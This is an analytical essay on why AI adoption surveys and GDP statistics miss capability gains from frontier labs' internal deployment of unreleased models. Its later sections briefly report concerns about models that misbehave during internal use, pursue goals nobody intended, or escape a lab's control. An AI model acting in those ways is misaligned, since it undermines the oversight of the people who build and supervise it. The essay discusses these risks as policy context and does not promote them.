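# Why economy-wide adoption statistics cannot detect capability gains inside frontier AI labs

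## How a model gets from an AI lab into economic statistics

Governments and economists follow AI mainly by counting its use. Statistical offices ask firms whether they use AI, national accountants add up what firms spend and produce, and analysts track the users and revenue of AI products. These figures describe diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, workers and households. Americans most often quote an adoption rate, which is the share of firms, or in some surveys of workers, who say they use AI in a stated period. The share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

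Frontier labs, or simply AI labs, are the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. A model's capability is what it can do when run well, whether or not anyone outside the lab can use it. Capability and diffusion often rise together, but they don't have to. A lab may have a much stronger model in March than it had in January and offer customers nothing new until the summer. In the meantime, it can use the stronger model in the research that leads to the next one. Whether an economic statistic could show any of this depends on when in a model's life statisticians measure it.

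### From training run to GDP

A model starts as a training run, a very large computation in which the lab adjusts billions of numbers until the resulting program handles language, code and other material well. Investment is the economic statistic most likely to register this. Servers and buildings enter gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, when companies buy or build them. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Spotlight on GDP Estimates*, the first GDP estimate appears about a month after the quarter ends, and two fuller ones follow at monthly intervals. The delay is short, but the estimates measure only spending, and a run that produces a breakthrough can cost the same as one that disappoints.

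The lab's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are the earliest measure of the model's capability, but they stay private until the lab chooses to publish them, commonly at release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes releasing frontier models with scores on certain research and coding benchmarks as standard practice. The delay is therefore the time between testing a model and selling it.

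Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release to customers. It can begin while the model is still being tested. Official statistics don't record it, because the lab's researchers get a better assistant but nobody outside buys anything and no customer has a new tool to report. Outsiders depend on what the company tells them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes that information as patchy and almost wholly voluntary. There is also no typical delay between internal use and release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did, and a lab doesn't have to release a model at all.

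The first public data on a model are its test scores and prices, which appear on or near the day of its release. Outsiders can then run their own tests. User counts and revenue figures follow when the company discloses them or a journalist gets them from a source. These are still company figures, and they have no fixed schedule unless the company reports to shareholders.

Official measurement of AI use starts with adoption by customers. The main American instrument is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks among businesses with employees. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of some 200,000. One panel answers in each two-week period, so each firm's turn comes every 12 weeks. The bureau had planned to publish results for the period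 that closed on 5 October 2025 four days later, but a government shutdown delayed them until 20 November. A firm that adopts AI just after its panel has closed may wait ten weeks to report it, but the national rate can reflect new adoption sooner because another panel is already answering.

The survey also includes a question about firms' plans to use AI. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and actual adoption by the end of June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). But firms can only plan around products they know of or can imagine buying, which excludes a model that exists only inside a lab.

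Measured effects on output come last. If customers produce more with the same staff, labour productivity, the ratio of GDP to hours worked, should rise. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) first published GDP for April to June 2026 on 30 July. Productivity figures take slightly longer. According to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, the first estimate comes within 40 days of the end of the quarter, a revision about 30 days later, and another roughly 60 days after that. For a quarter ending on 30 June, this means early August, early September and early November. The revisions can be sizeable. In one recent release, the bureau expected the later figure for productivity growth to fall between 1.0 percentage point below and 1.3 points above the first one about 80 percent of the time. Total factor productivity, the part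 of output growth not explained by growth in measured labour, capital and other inputs, is published only once a year.

Statistical offices publish reasonably quickly, taking four days for a survey and six weeks for productivity figures. The longer delays come earlier, between finishing a model and selling it as a product, and then between the product going on sale and customers reorganising work around it. Even a daily adoption survey would provide no more information about the period of internal deployment.

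### One lab at twice the speed

Suppose a lab finishes a new model in January and gives it only to its own researchers. By March, they do in one week the work that used to take them two. The lab has hired nobody and still sells last year's model to the same customers. Suppose also that 18 percent of American firms say they use AI in both January and March.

In this example, capability has risen, because the best model in existence can do more than the best model of a few months earlier, but diffusion has not. The flat adoption rate is correct, since it measures how many firms use AI and that number has not changed. If the lab itself was in the sample, it reported using AI in both January and March. The lab's internal deployment of AI did change, and with it the degree of AI research automation, meaning the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI systems.

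A lab might also give its staff a new model that they use to polish emails rather than to do research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, describes possible internal uses ranging from help with everyday queries, through work support, to a virtual worker that takes over whole projects. An outsider who knows that a lab is using a model internally therefore knows very little about how much research the model is doing there.

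Definitions of internal deployment differ. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when it is available *exclusively* to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside the lab and are also on sale outside. They instead define the category by task, covering research, generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining core infrastructure. The example supports their objection. If the lab had put its new model on the market in March, its researchers would still be working at double speed. The adoption rate might have changed because of the new customers, but it would have provided no more information about the researchers than before. Outsiders can at least test a model that is on sale, so an exclusively internal one is harder for them to assess.

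### What AI researchers do all day

"Twice as fast" is imprecise because a model may speed up some parts of research and not others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides research into four steps. Researchers first come up with ideas and decide which to pursue, such as a change to the training method that might improve performance. They then design experiments, which in practice means writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Next they run the experiments, sometimes by pressing a button and sometimes by spreading a job over many machines and watching for failures. Finally, they analyse the results, which inform the next round of ideas. AI can help at any step, and the paper applies the term "automation" to everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the entire cycle.

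The steps of AI research take very unequal amounts of time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers, who described forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as time-consuming, even for senior people. One estimated that a model able to carry out well-defined experiments on its own would automate 60 percent of their time. Eight interviews from 2024 are thin evidence for how lab researchers divide their time now, but the figure is useful for some arithmetic.

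If a project takes 100 hours, 60 of them engineering, a model that doubles the speed of the engineering cuts the total to 70 hours and makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. To reach the doubling in the example with help on engineering alone, the model would have to cut the engineering to 10 hours, a sixfold speed-up. Even if the engineering took no time, the other 40 hours of work would limit the overall gain to 2.5 times. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. As some steps get faster, the remaining steps increasingly determine how long the whole process takes. This is one reason some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected research automation to level off, while others expected models to take on the remaining steps before the limit began to matter. Either way, a claim that AI "does" a large share of the work at a lab means little unless it specifies which steps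 that share covers.

Toner and colleagues distinguish between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists propose hypotheses, set priorities, allocate computing resources and interpret surprises, while engineers implement, monitor, fix and speed things up. At the time of the workshop in July 2025, AI systems appeared to provide most of their value in engineering, especially coding.

Official job statistics are of little help with distinctions this fine. Economists who study automation normally start from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each. The closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything such a researcher does. The research organisation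 Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of over sixty tasks in six categories in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), and rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective and the list a first attempt.

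### Why a lab uses a model before it sells it

Part of the gap between internal use and release would exist even if labs had no strategic reason to delay. A lab's staff can use a model as soon as it exists, while customers have to wait for the lab to finish checking it and build a product around it. The staff who made the model also know its strengths and weaknesses better than any customer will.

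Stix and colleagues argue that labs have stronger reasons than convenience to keep models in-house, and that these reasons will grow. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI lab, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more to the lab in internal use than as a product, particularly if its work yields a better model that can do more of the job. Competition adds to the incentive. Rivals can use a released model in their own research and learn from it where the frontier lies, so a lab that believes the leader will take most of the market benefits from keeping its model private. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that companies will find the advantage of automating scarce expertise too valuable to give up. These arguments rest on incentives. Stix and colleagues acknowledge finding only limited public evidence of what labs actually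 do, and their suggestion that the most advanced systems may stay in-house for their whole working lives is a forecast.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that labs should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Labs had tended to tie safety testing to public release, which makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the buyer. A powerful model can cause harm before release because thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can misbehave during internal work. METR also warned that a lab could develop a model in secret and announce it only on release. The same reasoning applies to economic measurement, because measurements that start at release miss whatever the model did before it.

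People in the field mostly find the incentive argument plausible, but with a serious reservation about money. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The reasons given for secrecy were competitive advantage (12 interviews), the need to divide limited computing power between customers and a lab's own experiments (10), and security (6). Ten interviewees raised financial pressure as a reason to release models. Labs depend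 on investors' money and have to show growing revenue, and a startup founder pointed out that holding a model back is expensive. One student expected labs to compromise by keeping their largest models and selling smaller ones trained on their output. Field, Douglas and Krueger had invited 182 people and found some of the 25 through papers on self-improving AI, so the counts are better evidence of which arguments are in circulation than of how common each view is.

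Revenue pressure may well keep the gap short, but it doesn't close it, and a gap of a few months matters more if research inside the lab is moving twice as fast. Toner and colleagues consider it possible that an enormous acceleration inside AI companies would have few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside them. Some of their workshop participants thought that such systems would then need costly adaptation to other industries, which would further delay the visible effects and perhaps give governments time to respond.

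Suppose two economies have the same products on sale and the same customers using them, but research inside a few AI labs runs at its usual pace in one and at twice that pace in the other. A data series can reveal the faster research only if it would look different in the two economies.

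## What slow adoption does and does not imply about capability

Adoption is worth watching even if it reveals nothing about the research inside AI labs, because a technology changes work and output only when people use it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology*. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually as people found uses for them.

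If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about why adoption is slow, capability could still be accelerating. They don't argue that slow adoption rules this out.

### Four stages at four speeds

Their framework divides the path from research to economic change into four stages, which Narayanan (2026) illustrates with software in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference. Researchers first make models better at writing code. Companies then build that ability into products such as coding agents, which are models that use tools like a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. Early adopters learn by trial and error how to work with the agents. Finally, whole organisations adapt, perhaps by having software written for each team instead of buying one program for everybody. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has not really started,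 even in software.

His precedent is the electrified factory. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, kept the rest of the building as it was, and gained little. The gains came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they wanted it, and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years, partly because it also required new labour laws and new ways of hiring and training workers, so a better generator would have done little to speed it up.

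Narayanan finds similar obstacles to AI. A new medical treatment needs clinical trials that can involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. In software, he estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what the company ships, and AI has not shortened either task.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that people often confuse deployment, which only makes a capability available, with diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users turned to them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, though much of that use was for routine work such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who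 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

For questions about jobs, output or who benefits from AI, adoption data are the right measure, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan warned that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products are useful. Product uptake likewise doesn't show how good the best model is.

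### What the normal-technology view predicts about AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 made more people sympathetic to their view, they objected that neither the disappointment nor a breakthrough the next day would be a good reason to change one's mind about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on AI research automation has developed over the past year. In September 2025, they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. They also didn't regard it as central, because better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system. In a footnote, however, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if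 labs achieved recursive self-improvement.

By July 2026, Narayanan was calling it achievable in the lab but insisting it would not immediately put people out of work. He complained that the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a model proposes many small changes to a training method and keeps whichever ones work, which he considers a glorified version of an old technique. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI systems. He expects gains mainly where a computer can check the result, as it can with speed and efficiency.

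The opposing camp considers this point central. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and that the resulting models will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement by both sides, also records that the *AI 2027* side expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research.

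The normal-technology side has tested directly how close agents are to doing AI research themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes an experiment run with the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers. Agents were given each paper's main research question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access. The researchers then reviewed both results and rejected them. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they left more than half of their model-access budget unspent.

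Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment is still the right kind of evidence, because agents capable of open-ended research would probably have done better. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics, but they also report that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient. They expect quick progress on such tasks in the near term, and so expect some parts of AI research to speed up.

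### Testing a 22 percent adoption rate

Whether a figure is evidence of faster research depends on how probable it would have been in each case. The likelihood ratio makes the comparison exact:

likelihood ratio = probability of the figure if lab research has sped up ÷ probability of the same figure if it has not

Your updated odds of acceleration are the odds you gave it before seeing the figure, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so acceleration becomes more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

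Suppose the Census Bureau publishes an adoption rate of 22 percent. A statistician using the recent trend and the survey's usual error would have given that exact figure a 30 percent chance if lab research had kept its normal pace. If one lab had instead doubled its research speed with an unreleased model, other firms would still have the same products available at the same prices, so the chance of a 22 percent reading would still be 30 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the figure should not change anyone's estimate of the chance that research has accelerated, whether that estimate was 20 percent or 80 percent.

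The likelihood ratio may not be exactly 1, because a lab whose research has sped up might take computing power away from its customers and put a few of them off. If that lowers the chance of a 22 percent adoption reading from 30 percent to 27 percent, the ratio is 0.9, and a 20 percent belief that research has sped up falls to about 18 percent. An outside inspector's finding could be much stronger evidence. If the finding would turn up 60 percent of the time when research had sped up and 10 percent of the time when it had not, its ratio would be 6, and it would raise the same belief from 20 percent to 60 percent.

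More surveys don't help much. Ten figures that each have a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the 20 percent belief unchanged. If each ratio were 0.9 and the figures were independent, they would lower it to about 8 percent. But successive adoption rates are far from independent, because most firms that use AI in one month still use it in the next.

The size of the acceleration also affects whether adoption statistics could detect it. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from a claim by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI labs improve the efficiency of their methods by about 400 percent a year. Automated researchers might raise that to 480 percent, double it to 800, or in an extreme case increase it tenfold. No adoption survey could detect the difference between 400 and 480. A tenfold increase would probably lead to much better products before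 long, and adoption might then respond.

How soon the adoption rate responds to a better model depends on what is holding adoption back. Narayanan argues that AI's economic potential already exists and that capability is not what limits it. If so, even a far better model would change the adoption rate slowly. Well after the model went on sale, the adoption data would still be about equally likely whether or not research had accelerated (a likelihood ratio near 1). If customers instead adopt better models readily, a flat adoption rate would eventually be evidence against acceleration. Anyone who infers slow research from slow adoption therefore has to assume that adoption responds quickly to capability, which contradicts the normal-technology view.

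If labs need lessons from customers to improve their models, slow adoption would hold back capability too, and a flat adoption rate would be evidence against acceleration. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay from Second Thoughts, contrasts this normal-technology picture, where progress comes from feedback between research and real-world use, with *AI 2027*, where a superhuman AI emerges in relative isolation in a lab.

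Slow adoption could plausibly hold back capability in many kinds of work, since a lab can't learn how a hospital runs without going into one. This is much less plausible for AI research, because labs use their own systems for it. Toner and colleagues point out that frontier companies are very well placed to collect data on their own research but may struggle to get equivalent data from other industries. They think a company could conceivably automate AI research fully and still lack the data to make its systems useful elsewhere. One lab employee at their workshop was already using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself, and he needed no outside customers to do it.

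### Why rising adoption proves no more than flat adoption

By the same test, a rising adoption rate does not prove that research is accelerating. Suppose the 22 percent figure is up from 18 percent a few months earlier. That rise could come from firms learning to use the products they have, connecting them to their other systems and copying their competitors, all of which would happen even if labs were working at their usual pace. Narayanan expects the barriers to adoption to come down gradually even without further improvement in models.

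Use of the "thinking" models in ChatGPT rose dramatically when GPT-5 arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the rise to a change in product design, a feature that automatically switches users to the appropriate model. The capability was already on sale before then, but use was low. Usage figures would therefore have been a misleading measure of the pace of research both before and after GPT-5's release.

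Flat adoption statistics are also not evidence of a hidden acceleration. Hyperdimensional expects research automation to happen almost entirely behind closed doors, and warns that most of the public may not notice a dramatic acceleration in its early stages. Pundits would then dismiss the labs' promises as empty. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a flat figure, but the figure would be just as flat if the promises were empty. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone who gave a hidden acceleration a 20 percent chance before seeing the figure should still give it 20 percent afterward.

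Toner and colleagues found that people who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress can both use their assumptions to explain away contrary evidence as temporary. When current models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, for instance, the first group sees limited general intelligence, while the second blames the software tools and predicts a rapid catch-up. Adoption figures are particularly easy to fit into either view because both groups would have predicted them.

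### Is an unreleased model economically inert?

A defender of adoption data can accept all this and still argue that the statistics miss only capability gains that have no consequences yet. A model that nobody outside the lab can use doesn't treat patients or replace clerks. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and conclude that we needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities develop.

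A lab that uses a model in its own research has deployed it, though only to the few people building the next model. If the lab works at double speed for a year, it makes two years' worth of normal progress. Customers may be slow to use the resulting model, but it will be a bigger advance over the previous one, and outsiders will have had no more time than usual to prepare for it.

Some risks also arise before a company sells anything and do not depend on customers. Besides the theft and misuse that METR warned of, Toner and colleagues describe two dangers that grow as AI does more of the research. First, people understand and supervise less of the work, which makes it harder for the company to find faults in its own systems, including goals that nobody intended to train into them. Second, faster progress gives researchers, executives and officials less time to notice a dangerous capability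 and act on it. Workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme versions of these scenarios are, and the report supports them more with arguments than with measurements.

The objection is more convincing about economic effects. Some of the workshop participants expected systems that excel at AI research to need costly adaptation before they could do other work well. If they are right, an unreleased model would have almost no effect on employment or GDP until it was adapted.

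### Which claims need other evidence

The claim that AI will change the economy gradually could still be true, and adoption data are the right way to test it. Faster research in a few labs this year wouldn't refute it, because the claim is about what happens after a model is released.

Adoption data only partly support Narayanan's stronger claim, that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. These data show how slowly firms have adopted the models of the past few years. Whether firms would adopt much more capable models as slowly depends partly on how much data those models need to learn an unfamiliar job and how far simulation can replace slow real-world experiments. Toner and colleagues recommend measuring both.

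Adoption data can't support any claim about how near labs are to automating research, or how much difference automation would make. Narayanan and Kapoor use Amdahl's law to argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do would bring only a small overall gain. The size of the gain depends on how much of researchers' time those parts take up. One researcher gave Owen a figure of 60 percent, but if the share is 20 percent, the whole process becomes only about 1.25 times as fast. Finding the true share requires data from inside the labs.

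The advice to worry less about the speed of development needs separate support as well. Narayanan and Kapoor note that their case on safety overlaps very little with their case on the economy. On safety, they argue mainly that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals, and that this isn't especially hard. They may be right, but a low adoption rate isn't evidence that they are, because a lab could lose control of a model that no business in the Census Bureau's sample has used.

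## What business surveys ask about AI

The AI adoption rate that Americans quote most often comes from a single question in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). From September 2023 until the autumn of 2025, the bureau asked each firm about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The question listed examples in brackets, such as machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. On 17 November 2025, the bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions" and kept the examples.

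An accountant who used a chatbot to write advertisements, but not to prepare accounts, could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The Census Bureau intended the old wording to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) likewise describes the old wording as a conservative framing aimed at significant use.

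The old wording probably excluded most business use of AI as well. A survey of European firms separates uses of AI by purpose, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) gives the breakdown. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21 percent use it in production, 35 percent for marketing and sales, 31 percent for organising business processes and 23 percent for accounting.

### Series that don't join

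The old series started very low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) put the rate at 13.8 percent even in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications companies. Growth was slow at first and then picked up. Allen averages four successive surveys to reduce noise and finds a rise of 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, over the year to September 2025, which implies an increase from about 5.7 percent to about 9.6 percent.

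The new series began at 17.3 percent for the two weeks to 16 November 2025. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the bureau's figures from the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the national rate as 19.8 percent in early April 2026, 21.7 percent in late June and 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October.

The measured rate of AI use rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent when one phrase in the survey question changed, although American business had changed little between the last answer to the old question and the first answer to the new one. The St. Louis Fed treats the switch as a natural experiment and attributes the increase to firms being able to report uses that the old question had left out. The rewording added about seven points, more than the rate had risen in the two years of the old series. A single trend line from 3.8 percent to 24.6 percent therefore includes the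 effect of the rewording as if it were adoption.

A single correction factor would not make the two series comparable, because the size of the jump varied by industry. Allen finds a jump of 47 percent in professional services and 159 percent in manufacturing, where firms had evidently been using AI more in their offices than on the production line. The two series need separate charts, or at least a gap between the lines.

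The survey question now has a third wording. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the old legal definition. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the question that firms have answered since 19 October. It uses the phrase "Super Intelligence or SI", with an explanation that this was formerly AI, and has a new list of examples, including coding, pricing and customer service.

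In the first survey after the change, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, and in the next it was 25.0 percent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports a larger change in the share answering "do not know", from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, and notes that nobody has established the cause. The name and the examples changed together, so the published rates don't show the separate effect of each.

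Short-term movements within one series can also mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart showing AI adoption falling at large companies. The rate among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from around 14 percent to around 12 percent over the summer. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the rate for the same group had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. The newer figures come from the broader question, so their levels aren't comparable with those of 2025, but the decline clearly did not continue for long.

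### Fifteen business functions

From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the bureau also added a set of more detailed questions, the AI supplement, to its regular survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse the answers of about 117,000 businesses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The response rate was around 10 percent.

In survey data, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it.

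In the supplement, firms answer yes, no or "don't know" to whether they used AI in each of 15 business functions during the previous six months. Among firms that use AI, 52 percent use it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology. AI use is least common in distribution, production and sourcing. Most adopters (57 percent) use AI in three functions or fewer.

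The survey form includes a question on whether firms use AI in research and development. This isn't among the three most common functions, so at most 41 percent of adopters, or roughly 7 percent of all firms, use AI for it. This question is the survey's closest measure of AI research automation, but it is a poor one because a bakery that asks a chatbot for new recipes and a frontier lab whose agents run its experiments would both answer "yes".

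The survey asks separately whether employees used AI for any work-related task, so it produces one adoption rate for use by the business and another for use by its staff. On the employee question, 23 percent of firms said yes, or 41 percent weighted by employment. Bonney and colleagues conclude that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it, and sometimes don't use it where the firm has. Writing and editing is by far the most common use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, at 85 percent.

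### How one economy gave 18, 41 and 78 percent

Differences between surveys are larger still. Allen's note compares three respectable American surveys that, in late 2025, put AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent.

| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, December 2025 | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
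| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |
| Same survey | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |

Part of the difference comes from counting firms in some figures and workers in others. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it, then 10 percent of firms use AI, about 46 percent of workers use it, and 91 percent of workers have an employer that uses it. American jobs are also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms and have 56 percent of the jobs.

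Allen thinks such differences in whom a survey samples and what it counts are probably the biggest reason for the gap. A rough check using the AI supplement, which the bureau released a month after his note, shows that weighting explains less than he supposed. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the Census figure from 18 percent to 32 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures. The remaining 46 points separate two estimates that both weight firms by employment.

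Most of the remainder probably comes from differences in the questions and the respondents. The executives saw a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a factory with an old robot arm could count as using AI. BTOS respondents saw one general question about AI use in the past two weeks. Allen adds that executives may feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen also notes that some BTOS respondents don't know what their colleagues use, although about 10 to 11 percent did answer "do not know".

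The Census figures also look low next to the share of workers who use generative AI. If 41 percent of workers use it, the firms that employ them must account for more than 41 percent of jobs, because not everyone in those firms uses it. But the supplement's employment-weighted figure for firms with any AI use by staff is also 41 percent. The comparison is loose because the two surveys cover slightly different populations (the BTOS leaves out government, for example), but it suggests that a fair number of businesses report no AI use even though someone on staff uses a chatbot.

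### The European list

Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition, image recognition and text generation, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. It excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees.

In this survey, American firms appear to use AI less than European firms do, even though surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States. Economists at the St. Louis Fed think the survey's wording explains much of the discrepancy. Across Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. In early 2025, about 7 percent of American firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4 percent. If the European ratio held in the United States, about 34 percent of American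 firms would have been using AI for any purpose.

When the bureau broadened its question later that year, it got 17 percent, half the prediction. Leaving out the smallest firms makes little difference to the gap. The economists suspect that the list explains it, since a manager who would say no to "AI" may say yes to speech recognition. That may be right, but the prediction also assumes that American firms split their AI use between production and other purposes as European firms do, which nobody has shown. Either way, the true share of American firms using AI in 2025 is uncertain by a factor of about two, even without considering what they used it for.

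### What these surveys measure well

Uncertainty about the level of adoption matters less when measuring how adoption changes. As long as the survey's wording stays the same, the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in under a year is good evidence that AI spread to more American businesses.

In the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14 percent in retail. Sector figures are noisier than the national rate, with standard errors of about 1 to 3 percentage points according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington. A two-point difference between sectors is therefore usually too small to interpret, unlike the 25-point gap between information and retail.

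Firms' plans to use AI have been a useful guide to what they do next. The Economic Innovation Group noticed that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, and that growth in current use sped up about six months later. If anything, firms have lately underestimated adoption. In April 2026, they expected it to be about 22 percent by the autumn, and it reached 24.6 percent.

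The supplement also provides early evidence on jobs. Only 2 percent of firms said AI had reduced their employment, and 66 percent of users said it only helped with tasks their staff already did. These are the right data for deciding where to put a training programme or checking whether small shops are falling behind. Allen advises choosing the survey to fit the question: the BTOS for the share of businesses, the population survey for the share of workers, and the executives' survey for an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI through their employer.

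### What a yes leaves out

All these adoption rates use a threshold: each survey records a firm as 1 if it uses AI at all and 0 if it doesn't, and the adoption rate is the average. A firm that uses AI for a few minutes a week therefore counts the same as one that runs thousands of agents overnight, and the rate wouldn't change if every firm already using AI used a hundred times as much.

The adoption rate in a business survey can stay the same when AI use grows a lot and rise when it grows only a little. In a group of 100 firms, 25 might each use AI for an hour a week. If the same 25 use it for ten hours a week a year later, total use rises from 25 hours to 250, but the adoption rate is still 25 percent. If they instead stay at one hour and five other firms begin to experiment with AI for an hour a week each, total use rises only to 30 hours, but the adoption rate rises to 30 percent.

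Surveys that ask how much people use AI find that typical use is light. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the population survey that Allen uses, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job, and 12 percent had used it every day of the previous week.

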